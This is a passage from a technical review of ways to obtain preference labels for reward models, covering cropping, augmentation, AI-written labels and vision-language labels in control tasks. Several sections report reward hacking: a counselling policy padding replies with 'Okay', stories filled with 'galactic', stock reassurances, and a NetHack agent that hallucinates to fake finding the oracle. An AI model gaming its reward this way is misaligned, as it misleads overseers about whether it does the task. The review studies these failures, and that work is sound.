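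Paraphrasing is riskier because it can alter the detail that decided the comparison. A paraphrase of solution B that corrected 75 to 72 would make the label wrong. Wu and colleagues found their automatic paraphrases reasonable in small manual checks, but could not guarantee that each one kept the original meaning.

### Training on the beginnings of responses

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of cropping on text. They kept only the first part of both responses in every pair, trained Gemma-2B reward models on the shortened pairs, and tested the models on RewardBench. The table gives the overall scores. People wrote the responses in its last dataset, SHP.

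| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Keeping half of each response lowered the score little and sometimes raised it, while keeping a third or less lowered it on every dataset. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on the first tenth of each response averaged 70.5% accuracy, compared with 88% for full responses. The openings of two responses therefore often indicate which one the judge preferred.

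The gains are less impressive when broken down by category. With the first 40% of the Skywork responses, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on Reasoning but fell in the other three categories, including from 80.7% to 70.4% on Chat. With the first half of the RLHFlow responses, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% on Reasoning and fell by about one point on average in the other categories.

The gain in Reasoning is odd, because the last line often decides whether a mathematical answer is right. A flaw in the benchmark may partly explain it. Wu and colleagues noticed that every preferred mathematics answer in RewardBench puts its result in a LaTeX box, while every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. Training on the beginnings of responses could change how a reward model scores these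 formats without making it better at judging mathematics. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their method also differs from SURF's in that it saves computation but no labels. SURF gets many pairs from each label, while Qi and colleagues replaced each pair with one shortened pair. A test closer to SURF would start with a few hundred labelled pairs and check whether adding cropped copies made the reward model more accurate.

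Training the policy directly gave similar results. DPO on full Skywork responses raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on the first half of each response gave 25.2%, but the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than before DPO.

Qi and colleagues warn against aligning models by training on beginnings. They call this "shallow alignment", which can improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value. They found that a DPO-trained policy differed most from its starting model in the first tokens and much less in later ones. A policy could therefore learn to open its answers well and still make the mistake in solution B.

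### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu and colleagues assume that a preference can come from how well each response answers the prompt or from an artifact, their term for a feature unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response. In ordinary preference data both responses address the prompt, so when good answers also tend to be long, the labels may not show whether judges preferred them for their quality or their length.

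Changing the prompt separates the two causes. A long answer about train speeds becomes useless when the prompt asks for a poem, but its length stays the same. Liu and colleagues therefore give each prompt both responses from each of two other randomly chosen examples. With its own two, the prompt then has six responses, which form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, and simple rules label the other 14.

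- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins.
- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, so the label is a tie.

Suppose 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones use bold type, independently of each other. When only one response in an original pair uses bold, it is the preferred one 79% of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, 20% of winners and 20% of losers use bold, so bold type doesn't help predict the winner. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the 79% figure falls to 53%. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the extra pairs completely remove an artifact's effect on the label, but in this example a small effect remains because the original pairs are still in the training data.

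None of the 14 new labels depends on the judge's answer, because a response to the right prompt counts as better than a response to the wrong one whether or not the judge preferred it in the original pair. The extra pairs can train a reward model to use the prompt, but not to predict which of two relevant answers people would choose. They take little effort to add to human labels but cannot replace them.

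Many of these pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran a random half of them through a standard reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Together with the original 700,000 pairs, the kept pairs made 2.4 million training examples.

The new reward model, based on Gemma-2-9B, scored 84.15% on RewardBench, compared with 80.61% for the standard one. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard and from 78.5% to 83.9% on Safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on Reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong.

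They also used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained policies on these pairs with DPO. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality only from length.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
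| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

Most of RRM's benefit seems to come from correcting the preference for long answers. The plain win rate rose by only two points, and ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved 78% of RRM's gain in the length-controlled win rate. But RRM had a higher plain win rate than ODIN, so it probably corrected more than length. Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses. When the reward models later chose the best of 8 or 64 answers, RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the standard model did.

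### Paraphrases with the same score

Wu and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a form of augmentation on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each response has a score instead of a comparison. A language model paraphrased every response. If R(y) is the reward model's score for a response, R(y′) its score for the paraphrase, and s the true score, plain augmentation minimises

(R(y) − s)² + (R(y′) − s)²,

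which treats the paraphrase as a second example with the same label. Their preferred method, regularisation, minimises

(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²,

which penalises any difference between the two scores. They set α to 10.

Suppose the true score is 3. If the model scores the response 2.5 and its paraphrase 3.5, the first loss is 0.5 and the second is 10.25. If it scores both 2.5, the first loss is still 0.5 but the second falls to 0.25. Regularisation therefore puts much more weight on consistency.

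The next table shows percentage accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the same pairs after the changes in *reWordBench*. The 28 kinds of change range from paraphrases and typing errors to irrelevant text, and most differ from the paraphrases in the training data.

| Category | Standard: ordinary / changed | Augmented: ordinary / changed | Regularised: ordinary / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
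| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

Both methods made the reward model more consistent, especially regularisation. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose in every category except Safety, but accuracy on the ordinary pairs fell in all four categories under both methods, whereas a label-saving technique should raise it. The paraphrases might still help when labels are very scarce, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

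The regularised model chose responses at least as well as the standard model, despite its lower benchmark accuracy. A judge model preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of cases when each model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied the picks for fine-tuning. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the training paraphrases, so human evaluation would be a useful check.

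Reward models for robots have a similar weakness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. For some general-purpose models, one kind of rewording reversed the verdict on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to reward robot behaviour were much more consistent.

### Pairs built from a reward model's failures

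RRM and paraphrasing alter pairs without first finding where the reward model is weak. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for its mistakes instead. Their method, REFORM, uses a policy trained on the preference data to write good responses. At each step the policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and the search favours those that lower the reward while keeping the text fluent. This produces responses that should be good but get low scores. REFORM finds bad responses with high scores in the same way, using a second policy trained on reversed preferences.

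REFORM's search starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts best, and keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the original. On Anthropic's HH dataset, this added 4,253 pairs to 42,537. The RRM method added about 298,000 pairs to the same data, 70 times as many. REFORM was still more robust than RRM on average when Pathmanathan and Huang padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, though it did slightly worse with capitalised words.

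REFORM slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pairs, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops amount to three and nine pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the failures REFORM finds, which would make it a way of choosing queries. In their own experiments, they labeled each response by the type of policy that wrote it.

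Targeting also helped in an earlier study, *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which looked for prompts on which the policy was likely to write responses that the reward model would misjudge. For the worst 20% of prompts, Lu and colleagues added pairs in which a good answer to the prompt beats a good answer to a similar prompt. These pairs are harder than RRM's, whose borrowed responses can be about anything. The final policy was better than one trained with extra pairs for a random 20% of prompts, and about as good as one trained with extra pairs for all of them. The study also added examples to the policy's training data, so the reward model may account for only part of the gain.

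More recent work also automates the description of the faults. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs scored by a reward model and identified six likely biases, including a bias towards redundant elaboration and one towards prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data that targeted these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. Such augmentation is now common enough to serve as a baseline. *HARVE* (2026), which edits a reward model's final layer directly, compares its method with fine-tuning on data with three or five ordinary pairs for every pair that shows reward hacking.

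### Reward hacking after augmentation

A reward model can improve on a test of known faults and still have other faults that a policy can exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate test of counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

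Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model with more data. A language model had listed 20 habits that the policy developed during training. They used the policy's responses to build about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of these habits and the other showed at least one. They added these to the original pairs, which numbered roughly 30,000, and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained against it again improved on MindEval at first, then got worse while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it exploited were new.

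This is the strongest evidence against augmentation as a fix for reward hacking, though it covers only one task and one private reward model. How the team chose the extra pairs may also have limited their effect. A preferred reply had to score above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, so a fault missing from the list of habits could carry over into the new data.

The result is compatible with RRM's gains. Liu and colleagues' policies either picked from at most 64 answers or trained for up to two passes over a fixed set of pairs. The counselling policy trained for 200 reinforcement learning steps with 512 responses each, so it had many more chances to find the reward model's remaining faults. Developers who train only briefly against a reward model may benefit from augmentation that would fail in a longer run.

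Known biases have also persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that preferences for long, sycophantic and overconfident answers remained in five strong reward models. They correct the simpler biases inside the trained model, using few labelled examples and without changing the training data.

Baldo and colleagues instead correct the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model looks through 32 recent responses for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one to a list of penalties. A second language model checks every response against the list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. Over the last quarter of training, the counselling policy averaged 3.84 on MindEval with this method and 3.39 without it. The method needs no new preference pairs, but a language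 model has to judge every response.

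## Preference labels written by language models

AI preference labels remove the need for a human labeler, whereas pseudo-labels and augmentation get more use out of labels that people have already given. A separate language model reads the prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Researchers call RLHF with such labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Several published recipes, including Tülu 3's, depend on AI labels, so these labels are the obvious candidate to have replaced the control techniques in language-model training.

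### How a prompted model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, from a team at Google, describes the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts.

1. The prompt starts with instructions. A short version only asks which summary is better. A detailed one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as guidelines for human labellers do. A few solved examples can follow.
2. Next come the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. In one variant, the model first explains which summary is better, and the researchers add this explanation to the prompt.
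3. The prompt ends where the model has to write the number of the better summary. The researchers take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one.
4. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.
5. A reward model trains on the averaged probabilities with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the policy trains against the reward model.

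Suppose the model gives summary A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label is the average, 0.7. If the model's answer depended only on position, with 0.8 for whichever summary came first, A would get 0.8 and then 0.2. These average to 0.5, so the label would be a tie instead of a false preference.

A label of 0.7 also limits the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

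Prompt wording matters less than one might expect. With the short instructions, asking for an explanation raised the model's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. Solved examples mostly reduced agreement on summaries. With the detailed instructions, adding eight examples lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations also lowered agreement by about two to five percentage points.

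### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made the first prominent use of AI labels in *Constitutional AI*. They trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels on harmfulness, using 16 principles for judging responses, which they called a constitution. Large pretrained models seemed able to apply such principles. On 438 test comparisons, those that reasoned before answering came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

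Training begins with a supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, repeating this until each prompt has four revisions. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.

The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to each prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, receives one of the principles and a multiple-choice question with the responses as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label. This method produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied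 about 43% of the reward model's data.

When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its explanation usually indicated which response was better, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which holds the target gap in scores to at most 0.41. SURF does nearly the opposite by discarding predictions below its threshold and rounding the rest up to 1. Both approaches limit the damage from wrong labels, but Bai and colleagues' approach keeps every pair and reduces its influence.

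Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison is not quite fair to the human labels, which workers had supplied earlier, under instructions that led them to reward evasive replies. In the final test, workers were told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The AI labels had the advantage of newer criteria, which also matters in practice because a developer can rewrite 16 principles in an afternoon, while new human labels take weeks to collect.

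### Win rates and label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives a cleaner comparison because the human and AI labels cover the same pairs. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model wrote the AI labels, and the policies and reward models started from the smallest version. People judged the final responses. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each row, before and after a statistical correction for response length.

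| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI and human labels performed about equally. On summaries, more than half of the advantage over the SFT model came from greater length, whichever labels were used. In a third task, raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the model trained with human labels and 64% from the SFT model.

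Policies trained with AI labels did as well as those trained with human labels, even though their reward models were less accurate. On held-out human preferences, the reward models trained on AI labels scored 74.2% for summaries and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, against 79.3% and 76.0% for those trained on human labels. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Accuracy was also a poor guide to policy quality in a comparison of two prompts. Detailed instructions with an explanation led to a less accurate reward model than the short prompt did (74.2% against 77.9%), but people preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time.

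With the best prompt, the model's labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73% to 77%. This comparison probably favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and a human label $0.67 at Google Cloud's annotation rate. Each AI label takes two runs of the model, each with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. Labelling all 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human annotators. These estimates exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the model.

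Combining human and AI labels did not help. A policy trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Scoring responses directly

A judge model can also replace the reward model by rating each new response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating weighted by probability:

s = Σ i · P(i).

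If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1.

With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, a policy trained by direct scoring beat the SFT model on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model built from the same judge's labels. But direct scoring needs more calls to the judge. Eight passes over about 117,000 training posts require some 935,000 calls, while labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000. A developer who trains a reward model can therefore use a larger judge within the same budget. Larger judges agreed with people more often on summaries, at 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2, 73.8% for the middle one and 62.7% for the smallest.

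*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that labels derived from a model's ratings matched human preferences more often than the model's direct pairwise choices did, on 1,000-example samples of the same kinds of task. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same responses disagreed on 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. Ties may explain part of this disagreement, since two responses can receive the same rating, while a ranking usually requires picking one as better.

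According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers have since also used language models to assign rewards based on written rubrics, for tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

### The difference from pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label comes from the reward model being trained, which has learned from a judge's labels. An AI label comes from a separate model, trained on other data and prompted with a written criterion. Without human preference labels from the project, SURF's reward model would have no basis for labelling new pairs. A prompted model could still label them, although its developer may have trained it on human preferences collected elsewhere.

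A judge model's outside knowledge matters most for pairs unlike those that people have labelled. In the example of two solutions that differ only in giving a train's speed as 72 or 75 km/h, a judge model that can divide 180 by 2.5 can pick the correct one, while a reward model trained only on labels about tone has little basis for scoring it higher.

A separate judge's labels can also correct a reward model's mistakes, which pseudo-labels would reinforce. But the judge makes its own mistakes, and collecting more labels from it repeats them.

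The distinction blurs when the policy judges its own work, as it does in the last three rows of this table.

| Method | Labeller | Source of the criterion | Labeller changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | The reward model | A judge's labels | At every update |
| Constitutional AI | A separate language model | Written principles | No |
| Direct scoring by the starting policy | A fixed copy of the policy | Written instructions | No |
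| Self-rewarding language models | The policy | Written instructions | Every round |
| Log-probability self-reward | The policy | Its own probabilities | Every round |

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the policy writes several responses, scores them under a judging prompt and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The new policy repeats this in the next round. Its answers and judgements both improved over the rounds, though according to the paper the gains will probably level off in realistic use. The scores count as AI labels because they follow a written criterion, but the labeller can be trained on its own errors, as it can with pseudo-labels.

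*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. If one response has a probability of 0.02 and another 0.005, the first response's reward is higher by log 4, or 1.39. This method uses no instruction or outside judge, so its labels are closer to pseudo-labels. The paper cites experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. This is presumably because a capable model's more probable answers are more often correct.

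*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes another mixed case, in which a weak language model is trained on the labelled pairs and then labels the rest. It is a separate model, but it learns preferences from the project's own labels, much as SSRM's preference model does.

### Answers instead of labels

A model strong enough to judge answers can usually write good ones too. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model is more useful for judging answers or for writing them. They started from base models in several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, and took prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

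The RLAIF pipeline fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then labelled pairs of responses to the remaining 90%, and the model trained on these labels with DPO. The comparison model was fine-tuned on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no preference training. Both approaches usually beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone by a wide margin, but fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. The result was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 wrote the initial answers as well as the labels, preference training added little or nothing.

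The apparent benefit of AI labels therefore came largely from using a weaker model to write the answers and a stronger one to judge them. This finding is more convincing because the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final responses, which should have favoured RLAIF.

Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem with 100 possible actions to illustrate a likely reason. The teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even with 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's actions, preference training did worse than imitating the teacher, because the student rarely tried the best actions.

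Labels may cost more than written answers when a language model produces both. At the GPT-4 prices in the Google estimate, labelling one pair of 500-token answers in both orders costs about $0.072, assuming a 100-token prompt and 100 tokens of judging instructions. Writing one such answer costs about $0.033. For people, labels are usually cheaper because comparing two answers takes less effort than writing a good one. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback.

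Their argument also holds only if the teacher is better than the policy. In one of Google's dialogue experiments, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A frontier developer has no stronger model to imitate, so AI labels can still be useful to it.

### Dividing labels between people and models

Developers can use different label sources for different pairs. Anthropic had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harmlessness. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues had people check a small set of pairs and left the rest to models. The automatic stage kept an existing label whenever the reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 0.5, which means only that the model's prediction matched the label. Language models decided the other cases.

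In the first of its eight iterations, the team measured how much each part raised the average score on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had checked added another 0.9 points.

A second experiment varied how people did the checking.

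| Human checking | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| With notes on the task and the qualities wanted | 72.1 |
| With the notes, a strict protocol, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The three versions used different sets of pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so a quick human check had no clear advantage over a model's label. Most of the gain came from people carefully researching each pair, partly with the help of language models.

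More data did not make up for poor checking, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team suggests that its language models may have been too weak for the task, so stronger judges might narrow the gap.

### Known biases and their remedies

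Model judges tend to favour a response because of its position, its length or its similarity to their own writing. When Google researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model still chose the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. In these cases, the largest model usually favoured the first summary, and the smallest almost always favoured the second.

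Averaging over both orders, as Google did, cancels much of this bias. Skywork's pipeline randomises the order instead, which prevents a systematic advantage but leaves noise in individual labels. Melikidze and colleagues, in their experiments on choosing pairs, had the judge score each response separately on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. This avoids the problem because no response comes first. The labelling prompt in *RM-Distiller* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore the order, which is easier, but a developer would need to verify that it works.

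*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) has the judge answer the question first, then criticise the candidate answers by comparing them with its own. The paper reports that this method produces good labels with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the method could strengthen a judge's preference for answers that resemble its own.

None of these remedies corrects a bias toward longer responses, because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change their lengths. Combining several judges, as in Skywork's pipeline, can reduce a preference for one model's style but not a bias that all the judges share.

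Correcting a shared bias takes human labels, and adding a few to the training data is not enough. Suppose a judge model prefers the longer response in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in 55%. Mixing 1,000 human labels into 100,000 AI labels only brings the overall figure down to 69.9%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead have the judge label the 1,000 human-labelled pairs as well. The judge exceeds the human figure by 15 points there, and subtracting those 15 points from 70% gives the correct 55%. Their method applies the same idea to the DPO loss:

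corrected loss = average of ℓ(AI label) − average of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)],

where ℓ is the loss for one pair. The first average runs over the AI-labelled pairs and the second over the human-labelled ones. The weight w adjusts for responses that came from different models in the two sets.

The correction removes the bias, but its precision still depends on the human sample. If the judge and people disagree on 22% of pairs in this example, the corrected figure is about as precise as one from 1,240 human labels alone. The 100,000 AI labels then add only as much precision as 240 more human labels would, though they would add more if the judge agreed with people more often. The weight can also cause problems because it multiplies the importance ratios of two whole responses. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, Xia and colleagues report results close to those of training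 entirely on human labels.

Any such correction assumes that the human labels are sound. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) casts doubt on this with an experiment from psychology, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice to see whether the person notices. Annotators did not notice the swaps. Model judges were no better at checking their own choices, because they relied on superficial cues. Reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures, so a developer could miss the problem whether the labels came from people or models.

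*Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026) checks language models' judgements of what makes an answer engaging against the engagement that answers received on online platforms, instead of against human labels. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but did not reliably carry over to real answers, and the models may give too much weight to explicit logical presentation. Engagement is an imperfect standard because popular answers are not always good, but the result still suggests that agreement among model judges is weak evidence of what people want.

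### AI labels in place of the four techniques

AI labels have most clearly replaced pseudo-labels. SSRM used pseudo-labels in place of about 131,000 labels in its main experiment. At $0.06 each, AI labels for that many pairs would cost about $7,900, and the developer would not first need a reward model good enough to label the remaining pairs. Pseudo-labels are still better where the preference is hard to put into words, as with one user's taste, or where no capable judge is available. Cheap labels can still add very little, as with Skywork's gain of 0.1 points.

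AI labels reduce the need for relabelling, because a fixed judge can score each new response directly and no learned reward goes out of date. The criterion can still change, however. If Bai and colleagues had rewritten their principles, new AI labels for all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $11,000 by Google's estimate, compared with $122,000 for human labels.

AI labels cannot replace exploration, because a judge can only choose among responses that a model has already written. Bai and colleagues introduced the rewriting stage in Constitutional AI partly to reduce the need for exploration during reinforcement learning, and they found that using more principles made the revised answers more varied. Better responses do not help every policy equally. When Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on pairs built from Mistral 7B's responses, its win rate rose only from 45.0%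 to 47.6%, while Mistral reached 68.5% even with Llama's responses.

AI labels alone also do not make a reward model robust, which is the usual purpose of augmentation in text. The policies Anthropic trained against such a reward model learned to exploit it when training went on too long. They became too harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Using 16 principles instead of one made the reward model's scores more robust, which suggests that varied criteria help.

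Skywork's best results show how much careful curation can help. On pairs where the worse response has the more attractive style, its main eight-billion-parameter model chose correctly 86.5% of the time, while an earlier 70-billion-parameter model did so 54.0% of the time. But the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 54.8% after training on the same data.

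## Model-written preference labels in control tasks

Hardly anyone uses PEBBLE's and SURF's techniques on text, so experiments on text cannot easily show whether AI preference labels can replace those techniques. In control, all four techniques already work with a scripted teacher, and a model can take the teacher's place. If AI labels can replace the older techniques, combining the two should improve results little over AI labels alone. Researchers do not seem to have run that test in full, but the systems they have built provide partial evidence.

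### RL-VLM-F

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, to judge a simulated agent's behaviour. The developer writes only a short goal, such as "to open the drawer". Each label then takes two prompts to the VLM.

1. The first prompt shows the VLM two images from the agent's experience. It asks what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
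2. The second prompt repeats these questions with the VLM's answers and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1.

The wording is the same for every task except for the goal. Asking for the label in a single prompt lowered success on three of the four tasks where the researchers tried it.

The seven test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, three Meta-world tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three tasks with soft materials or liquid (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water). Gemini-Pro labelled six of them with budgets of 10,000 to 20,000 queries. It did poorly on the cloth task, so GPT-4V labelled that one, and a usage quota limited it to 500 queries.

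The VLM's labels worked at least as well as a scripted teacher's on every task except cloth folding. They worked better on the sweeping task, possibly because the scripted teacher's reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require. RL-VLM-F also beat methods that use a model's score for a single image as the reward, including one that prompted the same VLM for a score between 0 and 1.

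Wang and colleagues made the Meta-world tasks easier in two ways. They made the robot invisible in the images so that the VLM would focus on the object, and they started the gripper close to the object. The second change also reduces the need for exploration, since the robot soon touches the object by chance.

RL-VLM-F keeps PEBBLE's learning algorithm (SAC), its three reward models and its relabelling of the whole replay buffer. It picks query pairs at random instead of by disagreement among the reward models. The paper describes PEBBLE's exploration before feedback as part of the underlying method, but the published algorithm omits it. Each "segment" is a single image, so it cannot be cropped to a shorter segment.

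Choosing pairs at random may suit a VLM. The VLM's labels were more accurate when the two images differed more in progress towards the goal, but PEBBLE favours uncertain pairs, which tend to show similar progress. A selection rule that helps with a perfect teacher could therefore give a VLM the pairs it labels least accurately.

Relabelling is still needed because the reward model keeps changing, regardless of who supplies the labels. On Meta-world, the system retrains the reward model after every 40 labels, so a full budget of 20,000 labels would produce 500 versions.

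### Motif

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2 70B to label 500,000 pairs of observations from recorded games of NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of screens. The model first summarised what it knew about NetHack, then analysed both messages and chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and kept it fixed while training the agent with PPO.

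An agent trained only on the AI reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Training on both rewards raised the score further. An agent trained on both also succeeded about 30% of the time on a task that requires finding a character called the oracle, where no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations.

But the agent learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and then wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. It rarely went looking for the real oracle. When the task excluded hallucinations, the agent still succeeded sometimes, but less often. A slightly reworded labelling prompt led the agent to go down into the dungeon as intended.

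Relabelling would have no effect in Motif because the reward never changes. Motif also needs no exploration before feedback, since its recorded games are already varied. That variety came from ten training runs of a billion steps each, in which agents learned from the game's own score. A task without such a score would need another source of varied experience.

Klissarov and colleagues tested how much variety the reward model needs by removing pairs with observations from the highest- and lowest-scoring games. Cutting 25% from each end of the score range left about 100,000 pairs and barely affected the agent. Cutting 35% from each end left a few tens of thousands, and performance collapsed. The cuts reduced both the variety and the number of pairs, so either could have caused the collapse. Comparing these cuts with random cuts of the same size would help separate the two effects.

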